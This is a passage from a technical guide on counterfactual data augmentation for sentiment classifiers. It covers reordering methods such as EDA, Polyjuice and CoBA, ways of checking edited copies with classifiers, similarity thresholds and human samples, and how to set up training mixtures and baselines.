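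EDA raised average accuracy by 3.0 points with 500 training examples and by 0.8 points with full datasets, across five tasks and two older kinds of network. Swapping helped at settings up to 20% and helped less at 30% and above, where the result is close to a full shuffle. Wei and Zou expected little benefit for BERT, and later results support them. When Jin and colleagues tried EDA with four pretrained models on SST-2 and IMDb, accuracy fell in six of the eight comparisons and rose in one.

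Scrambling also seems unnecessary for the older networks. In *AEDA*, Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) insert punctuation marks at random, which shifts the words' positions but keeps their order. Their copies gave better results than EDA's on all five datasets they tried.

### Moving phrases with Polyjuice

Polyjuice, the GPT-2 program that edits a sentence according to a chosen code, moves larger pieces and usually keeps the grammar intact. Its "shuffle" code moves or swaps key phrases. In an example from Wu and colleagues, it turns "A dog is embraced by the woman" into "A woman is embraced by the dog". The "restructure" code changes the grammatical structure, turning the same sentence into "A dog is hugging the woman". Both new sentences are fluent and reverse who is embracing whom.

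Reordering parts of a sentence in a review can change its label or leave it the same. "The cast rescues the script" and "The script rescues the cast" praise different things, but both are fairly positive. Swapping the nouns in "The book is better than the film" turns it into praise for the film. Polyjuice doesn't determine whether the label changes. Across all the control codes and three tasks, crowd workers gave 40% to 63% of the copies the same label as the original.

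It's unclear how much the reordering helps in training. Wu and colleagues mixed copies from different codes, and *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* used all eight codes together on SST-2. Neither reports a separate result for "shuffle".

### Splitting a review into triples and rebuilding it

CoBA, the method that uses votes from several classifiers to choose words, reorders statements instead of words or phrases. It works on semantic triples, each a subject, predicate and object that together state one piece of the text. The procedure has five steps:

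1. A language model (GPT-4o-mini in the experiments) splits the review into triples. "I love In-N-Out" becomes (I, love, In-N-Out).
2. The program sorts the triples. Any triple that contains a shortcut stays as it is. Among the others, those with a sentiment-carrying word go to the next step.
3. The language model rewrites each of these to fit the opposite label.
4. The program shuffles the remaining triples, which contain neither kind of word, and deletes a few at random. (It can also swap gendered words at this point.)
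5. The language model writes a new text from the triples, in their new order.

Here is an invented negative review: "I watched this horror film with my sister. The plot is boring, and the music comes from the 1970s. The ending is disappointing, and the director also made a western." To keep the example short, suppose each of the five classifiers votes for two words instead of five. "Boring" gets five votes, "disappointing" three and "horror" two, so under a majority rule "horror" counts as a shortcut.

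| Triple | Treatment | Result | New position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. I, watched, this horror film | Keep | Unchanged | 1 |
| 2. I, watched it with, my sister | Shuffle | Unchanged | 4 |
| 3. The plot, is, boring | Rewrite | The plot, is, gripping | 3 |
| 4. The music, comes from, the 1970s | Shuffle | Unchanged | 6 |
| 5. The ending, is, disappointing | Rewrite | The ending, is, satisfying | 5 |
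| 6. The director, also made, a western | Shuffle, then delete | Removed | – |

The language model might then write: "I watched this horror film, and the plot is gripping. I watched it with my sister. The ending is satisfying, and the music comes from the 1970s." The copy is positive and keeps "horror", so it balances that shortcut as an ordinary flip would. Shuffling did not change the balance, but deletion made it slightly worse because "western" now appears only in the negative original.

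Deletion does little damage if it is rare. In the earlier example with "free", flipping all 100 reviews left the word in 100 negative and 100 positive reviews. If a tenth of the flipped copies lost the word, the counts would be 98 negative and 92 positive.

The sorting rule in step 2 is a bigger problem. Suppose the review had said "This horror film is boring". The triple would contain both a shortcut ("horror") and a sentiment-carrying word ("boring"). CoBA would leave it unchanged, so the complaint would remain in a copy labeled positive. This could happen often, because the classifiers disagree about many words and any word without a majority counts as a shortcut. It would be better to rewrite such a triple and tell the language model to keep "horror".

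Triples also lose connecting words such as "but", "although" and "despite", which usually don't fit in a subject, predicate or object, so the language model has to supply new ones in step 5. In their published prompt for this step, Jin and colleagues instruct the model to follow the order of the triples strictly, but they don't include the new label. If the triples contain both praise and complaints, the prompt therefore doesn't specify which sentiment should dominate. Adding the label would be an easy improvement.

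Jin and colleagues acknowledge that triples discard some nuance, and that they didn't extensively evaluate how accurately the language model splits and rebuilds the texts. The method is at least cheap. They estimate about $0.0005 per review for the splitting step, and about $2 in total for a dataset like IMDb. (These figures don't quite fit together, since 25,000 training reviews at $0.0005 would cost $12.50.)

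It's also doubtful that the shuffling adds much variety. Jin and colleagues converted copies from several methods into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how much of the variation 50 dimensions could capture. A lower figure means more varied copies. CoBA scored 64.3%, EDA 73.6%, and AugGPT, which has a language model paraphrase the text, 64.9%. Most of CoBA's advantage over EDA therefore probably comes from having a language model write the text. Jin and colleagues didn't test this directly by comparing the variety of CoBA's copies with and without shuffling. They did make that comparison for accuracy, and shuffling improved it slightly.

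### A published copy that keeps some complaints

Jin and colleagues publish an IMDb example of what the procedure does to a longer review. The original is a negative review of a film by a director named Penn, and a crowd worker had also reversed its sentiment.

| Original | Crowd worker's copy | CoBA's copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viewers "almost care" about the characters | They "truly care" | They "genuinely care" |
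| The story has real problems | It has none | It has "some interesting elements" |
| The brother's behavior has no real motivation | It has real motivation | It still has none |
| The timeline is "screwed up" | It is "accurate" | It is still "screwed up" |
| Penn lets a powerful climax slip away | Penn seizes it | Penn "delivers effectively" |
| The film is "not great" | It is "pretty great" | It is "great" |

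The new label is right, because CoBA's copy calls the film great and "definitely worth the watch", and most readers would take that as a positive review with reservations. The original was mixed too, since it said the film was worth watching.

But the copy may still cause myopia, because "screwed up" now appears once with each label. The crowd worker's copy avoids this. Jin and colleagues see the leftover complaints as an advantage, because they keep the copy near the decision boundary, the point where a classifier switches from one label to the other. They have a point, since real positive reviews contain complaints and a classifier should learn that the verdict can outweigh them. But leaving complaints in only works if the review has a clear verdict. If a review just lists faults, changing half of them would produce a text with no correct label.

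It is unclear which triples CoBA shuffles. Jin and colleagues describe shuffling all of them in one place and only those that contain neither kind of word in another. In the published copy, the rewritten opinion about caring for the characters moved from near the beginning to the end, so either the program shuffled everything or the language model didn't follow the given order. Shuffling only the neutral triples is safer, because moving opinions can change which one readers take as the verdict.

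### How much BERT-style models use word order

If a sentiment classifier barely uses word order, training it on reordered copies can correct little. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested whether classifiers use word order by fine-tuning BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on SST-2. They took equal numbers of positive and negative sentences that the models had labeled correctly, changed the word order, and counted how many predictions stayed the same.

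| Change to the sentence | Predictions that stayed correct |
| --- | --- |
| Shuffle single words | 84.0% |
| Shuffle blocks of two words | 88.4% |
| Shuffle blocks of three words | 90.6% |
| Swap two nouns | 97.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. If shuffling single words forced the models to guess on some sentences and had no effect on the others, about 32% of sentences would be affected, because half of the guesses would still be right. The same models did use word order when the task required it. When they had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, shuffling the words lowered their accuracy to 50.7%.

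A single strong word often seems to be enough to predict a sentence's sentiment. Pham and colleagues looked at the sentences that RoBERTa labeled correctly in all five random orders, and found the most important word in each. When a dictionary listed that word as positive, the sentence was always positive, and when it listed the word as negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time. They conclude that one word could predict at least 60% of the labels in the test data. But only 57% of the important words were in the dictionary, so the direct evidence covers about 37% of the test sentences.

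They also trained RoBERTa to detect swapped words before fine-tuning it on SST-2. This made the model about one and a half times as sensitive to word order but didn't improve its sentiment classification. Average accuracy fell from 94.5% to 94.2%.

Evidence about moving longer pieces comes mostly from other tasks. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compared BERT's representations of a text before and after shuffling. Their similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.89 for shuffled blocks of eight words and 0.72 for shuffled single words. *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026) shuffled whole sentences within posts about well-being. A BERT classifier's results hardly changed on one type of test set but dropped on others. Moving whole sentences is therefore less disruptive than moving words, but it isn't always harmless.

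### "But" and "although"

The label of some sentences depends on word order, which the average doesn't show. "The film is well acted but dull" is a complaint, while "The film is dull but well acted" contains the same words and is closer to a recommendation. *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (2016) uses the rule that in a sentence of the form "A but B", the sentiment of B generally dominates.

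*Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer, 2018) found that 11.5% of SST-2 test sentences have this form. Its results are averages over 100 training runs per model. A convolutional network, an older kind of model, classified 86.0% of all sentences correctly, but only 78.7% of those with "but". With word representations from ELMo, a pretrained model that takes context into account, the scores were 88.9% and 86.5%. Adding the rule by hand raised accuracy on "but" sentences by 4.7 points without ELMo and by only 0.7 with it, so the model with ELMo had apparently learned most of the rule from the data.

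*Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) reports a similar pattern on 410 sentences whose halves had opposite sentiments. A classifier scored 84.6% when given the whole sentence and 84.4% when given only the part after "but". The researchers had selected sentences in which that part matched the correct label, so the result shows that the first half adds little in such cases, but not how often the rule holds.

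People often disagree about these sentences too. Krishna and colleagues asked nine workers to rate each of 447 test sentences containing "but" or a negation, from 0 for negative to 1 for positive. Only 213 had an average above 0.9 or below 0.1. "Flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" averaged 0.56. A program that swaps the halves of such a sentence may therefore produce a copy with no clear label.

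"Although" works differently because it marks its clause as the weaker point wherever the clause appears. *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?* (2023) gives the example "I like this movie although it contains violent scenes", in which the second clause softens the praise. Moving the "although" clause to the front doesn't change the opinion. Replacing "but" with "although" is therefore a safe way to reorder a "but" sentence, so "well acted but dull" can become "dull, although well acted".

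Reordering produces a counterfactual about sentiment only in contrast sentences. "Well acted but dull" with a negative label and "dull but well acted" with a positive one form a flipped pair, and a classifier can separate them only by using word order. A few hundred such pairs might teach a BERT-style model more than thousands of shuffled copies, if people check the labels.

### What a program may move

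A part of a review can be moved without changing its meaning if its negation, its connecting word and the name of the thing it describes move with it. The name is easy to miss. In the restaurant example that Jin and colleagues use to explain triples, "I love In-N-Out" is followed by "Their burger feels incredibly fresh". If the burger sentence came first, a reader wouldn't know whose burger it was.

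| Part of the review | What may move | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral fact | The whole statement, if it names its subject | "The music comes from the 1970s." |
| Opinion | The whole statement, with any negation | "The plot is not boring." |
| "Although" clause | The clause, together with "although" | "Although it is well acted, the film is dull." |
| "But" sentence | The sentence as a whole, without swapping its halves | "The film is well acted but dull." |
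| Comparison | The sentence as a whole, without swapping the nouns | "The book is better than the film." |
| Change of mind | Nothing within the sequence | "At first I hated it. By the end I loved it." |

For a method like CoBA, this means storing a contrast, a comparison or a change of mind as one unit rather than as several triples, and shuffling only the neutral statements around it. Someone who prompts a language model to flip the sentiment of whole reviews can skip the shuffling step and get most of the variety by asking for different sentence structures.

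## How edited examples go wrong, and how to catch them

An edited copy can have the wrong label, differ too much or too little from the original, or contain traces of the editing that a classifier can learn. These faults need different checks, and a check for one can make another worse.

### What a wrong label does

The simplest fault is a copy that gets the opposite label although its sentiment hasn't changed. Suppose "boring" occurs in 100 negative reviews and no positive ones, and every review gets one copy with the opposite label. Successful edits remove "boring", but failed edits leave it in texts labeled positive. If a share $e$ of the edits fail, a share $1/(1+e)$ of the texts containing "boring" are labeled negative. The last column shows the shortcut "free" from the earlier example, which stays in every copy. Before the copies are added, 80% of the texts containing it are labeled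 negative.

| Edits that fail | "Boring": negative / positive | "Boring": share negative | "Free": share negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 / 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 100 / 10 | 91% | 50% |
| 50% | 100 / 50 | 67% | 50% |
| 76% | 100 / 76 | 57% | 50% |

Failed edits make "boring" less useful, but they don't bring the shortcut back, because "free" appears under the opposite label whether or not the edit worked. This may be why some of the programs that Howard and colleagues compared improved accuracy even though most of their copies failed a hand check. (The last row uses the highest failure rate from that check.)

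### Filtering with a classifier

The easiest check is the one used by AutoCAD, the infilling program, which discards a copy if a sentiment classifier's prediction differs from the intended label. If the classifier was trained on the original reviews, this check also discards good copies that the classifier mislabels because of a shortcut, which can undo part of the rebalancing.

Suppose all 100 edits of the "free" reviews succeed, giving 80 positive copies and 20 negative ones. The filter is more likely to label a review negative if it contains "free", so it correctly labels only 60% of the positive copies but 95% of the negative ones. It keeps 48 positive and 19 negative copies. Including the originals, "free" now occurs in 99 negative and 68 positive reviews, so 59% are negative, compared with 50% if every copy were kept. The filter removes 33 correct copies and leaves almost a third of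 the original imbalance.

Checking copies with a classifier can also let bad ones through. If an edit fails to reverse a positive review that contains "free", the classifier may label the copy negative anyway, so the copy passes the check.

When the classifier disagrees with an edited copy's intended label, either the edit failed or the copy is an example the classifier badly needs. A person can usually tell which in a few seconds, so it's better to send these copies to a person than to delete them. If nobody can read them, the model that checks the labels should at least have different training data, such as product reviews if the classifier is for film reviews. A strong language model could also check them.

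### Comparing the copy with the original

In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) use a second classifier that takes both the original and the edited copy as input. In one of their examples, "This movie is great" becomes "This movie is supposed to be great". A classifier given only the copy may predict a positive label because of the word "great", but one given both sentences can learn from a few examples that adding "supposed to be" tends to reverse the label.

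The pairwise classifier receives the original sentence, its label, the edited copy, and the first classifier's predictions for both texts. The researchers tested it on 1,000 copies of SST-2 sentences from Polyjuice, a program whose edits only sometimes reverse the sentiment. People labeled 100 of the copies. The pairwise classifier learned from these and labeled the other 900. The researchers then trained the sentiment classifier on all 1,000.

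The table gives error rates, so lower is better. The first column of figures is a simple average over eight kinds of edit.

| Labels for the copies | Edited sentences | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No copies | 19.2% | 9.2% | 15.7% | 20.0% |
| 100 human labels, other copies dropped | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| 100 human labels, 900 from a fixed rule | 7.3% | 11.3% | 15.9% | 21.5% |
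| 100 human labels, 900 from the sentiment classifier itself | 6.9% | 9.3% | 15.8% | 20.5% |
| 100 human labels, 900 from the pairwise classifier | 1.9% | 7.2% | 10.4% | 12.9% |

(The fixed rule reverses the label for negation edits and keeps it for all others.)

In the fourth row, adding 900 copies with the classifier's own labels gave a higher error on edited sentences than dropping those copies, and it didn't help on the other datasets either. In the second row, 100 human labels account for about four fifths of the total improvement on edited sentences. At $0.15 per check, as in Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's study, those labels would cost $15.

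For the version in the last row, Balashankar and colleagues also trained Polyjuice to produce copies that the pairwise classifier was unsure about. Without this step, the error was the same on IMDb but higher on Yelp (13.1%) and Amazon (17.2%).

The method depends on training data that includes the right kinds of edit. When the researchers left one kind out of both classifiers' training data, the error on that kind was between 5% and 13%. They acknowledge that wrong labels from the pairwise classifier could accumulate and that they do nothing to control this.

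### Checking each opinion separately

A review can praise one thing and criticize another, and a single prediction for the whole text doesn't show which opinions an edit changed. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, from July 2026, deals with this for opinions about single aspects of a product. Its program rewrites the phrase about the chosen aspect, repairs the grammar, and accepts the copy only if it passes six checks:

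1. A classifier predicts the opposite sentiment for the chosen aspect.
2. The predictions for all other aspects stay the same.
3. The copy's meaning is close to the original's, according to numerical summaries of the two sentences.
4. Few words have changed.
5. A language model finds the text fluent.
6. The copy doesn't contradict itself.

The sixth check rejects "The trackpad is poor and smooth", an edit of "The trackpad is nice and smooth". The first check should reject a copy that changes "It is easy to use" to "It is a bad laptop", because the new sentence is negative but no longer gives an opinion about ease of use.

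The researchers trained a classifier with copies from several sources. The contradiction rate is the share of accepted copies that an outside evaluator later judged inconsistent. Robustness is the classifier's performance on edited test pairs.

| Copies added | Contradiction rate | Accuracy | Robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 87.2% | 62.8% |
| Word list | 46.7% | 86.8% | 64.1% |
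| Edits to a graph of the sentence's meaning | 32.8% | 86.9% | 65.3% |
| Prompting alone | 14.6% | 87.6% | 68.7% |
| All six checks | 4.6% | 88.4% | 74.6% |

Methods with lower contradiction rates produce more robust classifiers, though the methods also differ in other ways. Nearly half of the copies made with a word list contained contradictions, and training on them slightly lowered ordinary accuracy.

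Removing checks one at a time shows more clearly what each one does. Without the sixth check, the program kept 74.5% of its candidates instead of 68.9%, and the contradiction rate tripled to 13.8%. Without the second check, slightly more copies reversed the chosen opinion (94.1% instead of 92.4%), but the share that preserved the other opinions fell from 91.1% to 69.6%. A filter that tests only whether the label flipped would therefore have scored the worse program higher.

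The first two checks use a classifier, so they can be circular in the way described above. The robustness test may also favor the validated copies, because the same program seems to have produced the test pairs. The 1.2-point accuracy gain doesn't have this problem, but it's small.

For whole reviews, the second check should be reversed, because every opinion should change. A language model could list the opinions in the original and flag any that remain in the copy. This would have caught the copy from Jin and colleagues in which the timeline was still "screwed up".

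### Prompted copies that pass a check and still do harm

Passing a label check doesn't guarantee that an edited example helps. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma3-12B, an open language model from Google, to sort sentences by topic in seven languages. They used two datasets, one with topics such as sports and politics and the other made up of Bible verses. Adding counterfactuals from a direct prompt lowered average accuracy from 92.5% to 91.8% on the first dataset and from 76.9% to 75.2% on the second. Accuracy fell in nine of the 14 combinations of language and dataset, stayed the same in four and rose in one.

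The researchers kept only those of these copies to which the model itself assigned the new label. But the same model generated the copies, checked their labels and was then trained on them, so an error in how it represented a topic could pass through all three steps.

The researchers then trained the model to prefer edits that change the label but little of the text. Copies from this version raised accuracy slightly, to 93.1% and 77.2%. All these differences are small. Topics are probably harder to edit than sentiment, because a sentence can stop being about sports without clearly being about politics, while a review that stops being negative is often positive.

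*Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar contrast for new training examples rather than edited copies. Both of its methods used the same language model and prompts. Unchecked examples rarely helped and often lowered accuracy, while examples that passed a label check matched or improved on the baseline.

### Copies that change too much

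A copy can have the right label and still be of little use because it has lost the words it was supposed to balance. If the copies keep "free" with probability $k$, the imbalance shrinks to $(1-k)/(1+k)$ of its original size, the same formula as for flipping only a fraction of the reviews. If half the copies lose the word, a third of the imbalance remains. An easy check for any suspected shortcut is to count how many of the originals containing it have a copy that also contains it.

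For shortcuts that nobody suspects, a program can measure overall similarity. Yang and colleagues use MoverScore, a measure originally designed for judging machine translation, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts. The crowd workers' copies scored 0.74 on average and never less than 0.55, so the researchers took 0.55 as the minimum for automatic copies. They then trained BERT on equal numbers of copies from above and below this threshold:

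| Training data | IMDb | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals | 87.4% | 80.0% | 72.6% | 84.3% |
| Originals and copies above 0.55 | 90.6% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 87.9% |
| Originals and copies below 0.55 | 87.1% | 79.5% | 73.8% | 79.0% |

On Yelp, the less similar copies lowered accuracy by more than five points, and the more similar ones raised it by almost four. The comparison between the last two rows is fair because both use about 3,400 texts. The comparison with the originals is less certain because this table lists 1,700 original reviews, while another table in the paper gives the same Amazon, Twitter and Yelp results for 3,400. If 1,700 is right, some of the gain comes from having more data.

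The experiment also doesn't show whether too much change caused the drop on Yelp, since copies that score below 0.55 may be garbled or have the wrong label, and either fault could explain the drop.

Yang and colleagues found similar damage from copies made by two style-transfer programs, which rewrite a text to reverse its sentiment. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews fell from 80.0% to 77.2% with one program's copies and to 71.3% with the other's.

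A minimum similarity threshold doesn't catch unchanged copies, because they get a perfect score. Language models sometimes return the original text unchanged, a problem that Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce. If such a copy gets the opposite label, the pair presents the same text as both positive and negative, and the classifier can learn nothing useful from it. A program can easily find exact duplicates, but a long review with one changed word is almost as bad and also scores close to the maximum. It makes sense to set an upper limit on similarity as well as a lower one.

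### Copies that change too little

Fan and colleagues describe a myopia in which a classifier stops using opinions that the edits left in place. The same myopia appears in an earlier model from *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021), which can be used to calculate when incomplete edits are worse than no edits.

In the model, each text has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, with equal probability. Its features fall into three groups: sentiment features that the editor changes, sentiment features that the editor misses, and shortcuts. Each group's values are $y\mu$ plus random noise of variance 1, where $\mu$ is a vector that differs between groups. The squared length of $\mu$ measures how strongly the group predicts the label. The squared lengths for the two sentiment groups add up to 1, and the squared length for the shortcuts is also 1.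 Let $a$ be the edited features' share of the sentiment total, so the missed features' share is $1-a$.

An ideal edit moves the edited features to the average for the opposite label. The missed features keep their values while the label reverses. Their average is $\mu$ times the label in the originals and $-\mu$ times the label in the copies, so over the whole training set they have no correlation with the label, and neither do the shortcuts. Linear regression therefore gives both groups a weight of zero, and nothing in the data distinguishes the missed features, which express an opinion, from the shortcuts, which don't.

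Joshi and He compare each trained model with an ideal one that uses all the sentiment features and no shortcuts. The error is the average squared difference between the two models' outputs, on test data where the shortcuts no longer predict the label. It works out as

$$\text{originals only: }\frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{originals and copies: }\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}.$$

| Edited share $a$ | Error with copies | Error without copies |
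| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.17 |

The copies help once they change more than half of the sentiment. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, about 0.767, because their Appendix A omits a term. The error depends on the average product of the edited and the missed sentiment features, which they set to zero. But both groups of features follow the label, so they are correlated in the test data. Restoring the term gives the formula above and a threshold of 0.5.

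The threshold also depends on how strong the shortcuts are. If their squared length is $s$ instead of 1, the same calculation gives an error of $s/(2(2+s))$ without copies, and the copies help when

$$a>\frac{1}{1+s}.$$

In a linear model with unlimited data, edits must change 80% of the sentiment before they help if the shortcuts are weak ($s=0.25$), but only 20% if they are strong ($s=4$). Incomplete edits are therefore worthwhile when the training data have a serious shortcut, and risky when they don't. The exact thresholds apply only to this model, but stronger shortcuts should lower the threshold in other settings too.

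### Edits of an unfamiliar kind

Joshi and He also looked for this effect in real data, though not in reviews. One task was inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edited versions, all made with the same kind of edit, and tested it on examples with other kinds of edits. They compared it with a baseline trained on 1,400 originals.

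| Training data | Tested on word replacements | Tested on insertions | Tested on negations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals only | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| With word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| With insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| With phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on one kind of edit helped with that kind and often hurt performance on others. The largest drop, 14 points, was for a model trained on insertions and tested on negations, although that test had only 80 examples. Training on phrase replacements worked better for unfamiliar edits, probably because that category is broad and includes many single-word changes.

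The results were more encouraging in a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Training with word replacements beat the baseline on all five kinds of edit in the test, but training with negations did slightly worse than the baseline on two.

Joshi and He reduced the harm in the inference task in two ways. When they used 7,000 examples, only 10% of them edits, the model trained with insertions did about as well as the baseline on word replacements and negations. When they instead kept the total at 1,400 but mixed in more kinds of edit, accuracy rose on a different inference dataset.

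Sentiment classification may suffer less than inference, since reviewers usually express their verdicts in a few recognizable ways. But the same test would be easy to run on reviews. A researcher could train a classifier on antonym copies and test it on crowd workers' edits that add sarcasm or a qualifier such as "supposed to be". If the classifier did much worse on these edits than on simple word replacements, the copies would need more variety.

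### Testing whether the editor chose the right words

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues propose a way to test the edited copies without reading them. They replace chosen words in the original training reviews with random ones, train a classifier on the result, and measure how its accuracy changes. If the editor changed the words that carry the sentiment, replacing those words should lower accuracy on reviews from any source. Replacing the remaining words should lower accuracy on reviews similar to the training set, where shortcuts work, but do less harm, or even help, on reviews from another source.

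A support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, trained on the 1,700 original IMDb reviews reached 87.8% accuracy on IMDb and 79.9% on Yelp. Noise in the words that people had marked as relevant to the label lowered accuracy by about 11% on IMDb and 29% on Yelp. Noise in all the other words lowered it by about 10% on IMDb but raised it by 1.5% on Yelp.

This helps answer a question Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton left open about whether the words editors leave alone predict the label because they express opinions the editors missed or because they are shortcuts. If missed opinions were the main reason, replacing these words should have hurt performance on Yelp too, because complaints about films and restaurants share many words. The small gain on Yelp suggests that shortcuts mattered more, at least for this classifier.

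The pattern did not appear when Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues chose the words by attention, the weight a network gives each word when it combines information. This is another reason not to let a classifier alone decide what to edit. Testing a new editing program this way takes only a few extra training runs and some labeled reviews from another source.

### Traces of editing

Even a correct edit can leave signs that someone changed the text. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton worried that a classifier might learn to recognize revised reviews and treat them differently, so they trained models to tell originals from revisions. BERT was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two simpler models scored 67.4% and 69.2%.

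The danger is that a shortcut could survive in a different form. In the originals, 80% of the reviews with "free" are negative, and in the flipped copies 80% are positive. A classifier that could always tell the two apart could use "free" as a negative sign in originals and a positive sign in copies, and be right 80% of the time. If it recognizes the source 77.3% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the label, it would be right in

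$$0.773\times0.8+0.227\times0.2\approx66\%$$

of cases. So just over half of the shortcut's advantage over guessing would remain. New reviews look like originals, and the classifier would apply the old shortcut to them.

This is a worst case. A linear model can't treat "free" differently depending on context, because it gives the word the same weight in every text. BERT could, but training does little to make it do so when the sentiment-carrying words already predict the label. BERT's accuracy on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp data improved after training on these revisions.

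Traces of editing are more dangerous when the edited copies mostly have one label. If a program flips only negative reviews, every copy is positive, so any sign of editing indicates a positive label. A filter can create a similar imbalance by accident if it rejects more copies with one label than with the other.

Editors' habits can also create new shortcuts. In the inference data, editors often produced a contradiction by adding a word such as "not", which made negation words an even stronger sign of contradiction. Joshi and He tested models on sentence pairs that contain a negation but don't contradict each other. Training with the edited pairs lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% on one such test and from 63.3% to 55.7% on another.

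Something similar could happen with reviews. To make a negative review positive, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's workers most often inserted "great", "good", "best", "even", "well" and "amazing". Most of these words express praise, so it does little harm if a classifier links them more strongly to positive labels. But "even" isn't praise, and linking it to positive labels could cause errors. Some workers also put quotation marks around praise to suggest sarcasm. If many did this, a classifier could learn to treat any quotation mark as evidence of a negative review, including the ones around a film's title.

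A simple check is to compare originals and copies with the same label and list the words that are much more common in the copies. Words on this list that express no opinion are probably traces of the editing. If a language model does the editing, it can also paraphrase some of the originals without changing their sentiment. Its style then appears in texts with and without reversed labels, so it no longer distinguishes them.

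### Copies made without knowing the context

An editor has to guess what the reviewer meant, and the most likely guess is sometimes wrong. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) analyze this problem in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, using a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful. The reviewer's sentiment is a shortcut the classifier should not rely on, so the edited reviews should change the sentiment and keep the helpfulness label.

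In their example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic, and half of each group like the product. Sarcasm changes how sentiment affects the tone of the review:

| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straightforward | Positive tone | Negative tone |
| Sarcastic | Neutral tone | Positive tone |

Suppose an editor sees a review with a positive tone. The reviewer is 90% likely to be straightforward and like the product, so the editor assumes this and writes a copy with a negative tone. But the reviewer might instead be sarcastic and dislike the product. If that reviewer had liked it, the review would have had a neutral tone, and no copy covers this case. The classifier learns to ignore the difference between a positive and a negative tone, but it may still use a neutral tone to make predictions.

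The gap closes if the training data include enough neutral reviews, because under the same rules a copy of a neutral review has a positive tone. So the problem is worst when neutral reviews are rare. Mouli and colleagues prove that the problem can arise in general, but they don't measure how often it does in real data. They propose making copies for every likely context, for example by suggesting several contexts to a human editor.

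When sentiment is the label, an editor who misreads the original review can produce a mislabeled copy. For example, an invented negative review might read, "A masterpiece. I only fell asleep twice." An editor who takes "masterpiece" literally might change it to "disaster", producing an openly negative review labeled positive. Giving the editor the true label avoids most of these errors, because a text full of praise with a negative label is probably sarcastic. Antonym programs can't use the label to interpret sarcasm, so it's safer for them to skip reviews in which most of the listed words contradict the label.

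### How many copies to read

Every automatic check misses some errors, so someone should still read a sample. If 10 out of 100 randomly chosen copies have the wrong label, the true failure rate is probably between 6% and 17%. With 30 out of 300, the range narrows to between 7% and 14%. For training data, 100 copies are usually enough, because you would improve the prompt and try again whether the rate was 6% or 17%. If none of the 100 fail, the true rate is probably below about 3%.

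It's better to draw half the sample from negative reviews edited to be positive and half from positive reviews edited to be negative. If reviews with a suspected shortcut fail more often than others, they need a separate sample.

Discarding the failures also affects the balance between the labels. In the "free" example, suppose a fifth of the 80 positive copies fail and all 20 negative copies succeed. Discarding the failures leaves "free" in 100 negative and 84 positive reviews. Giving each remaining positive copy a weight of 1.25 restores the balance, as does replacing the 16 failed copies with new ones. New copies are preferable if the failures have something in common, such as sarcasm, because then the remaining copies don't represent them.

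## Training on the mixture and measuring accuracy

Fine-tuning on originals and edited copies uses one shuffled dataset and the usual loss, which treats a copy like any other labeled review. Measuring the benefit of the copies is harder, because adding unedited reviews also improves a classifier, and a classifier can score higher on an ordinary test set by using the shortcuts that the copies are meant to weaken.

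### Setting up the mixture

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton combined their 1,707 training reviews with one revision of each. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT in batches of 16 texts, cut each review off after 350 tokens, and made up to 20 passes over the data. They stopped sooner if the loss on the validation set, a separate group of labeled reviews, did not improve for five passes.

A review and its edited copy need to be in the same split. If the original were in the training set and the copy in the test set, the classifier would already have seen most of the test review under the opposite label. The validation set should also include copies, because choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on originals alone would favor the one that made the best use of shortcuts.

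Adding an edited copy of every review doubles the dataset. At 16 texts per batch, it also doubles the number of updates per pass, from 107 to 214. Either change can improve accuracy, so a fair baseline needs the same number of texts, with more unedited reviews in place of the edited copies.

The comparison also needs three test sets. Revised reviews check most directly for shortcuts. Original reviews show how much accuracy on familiar data drops when the revised copies are added to training, and reviews from other sources show whether a gain depends on the habits of whoever wrote the revisions.

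### BERT and the crowd workers' revisions

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained BERT on six sets of film reviews and tested it on 488 original reviews and their 488 revisions.

| Training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,707 originals | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revisions | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,707 originals and 1,707 revisions | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 90.2% | 86.1% |
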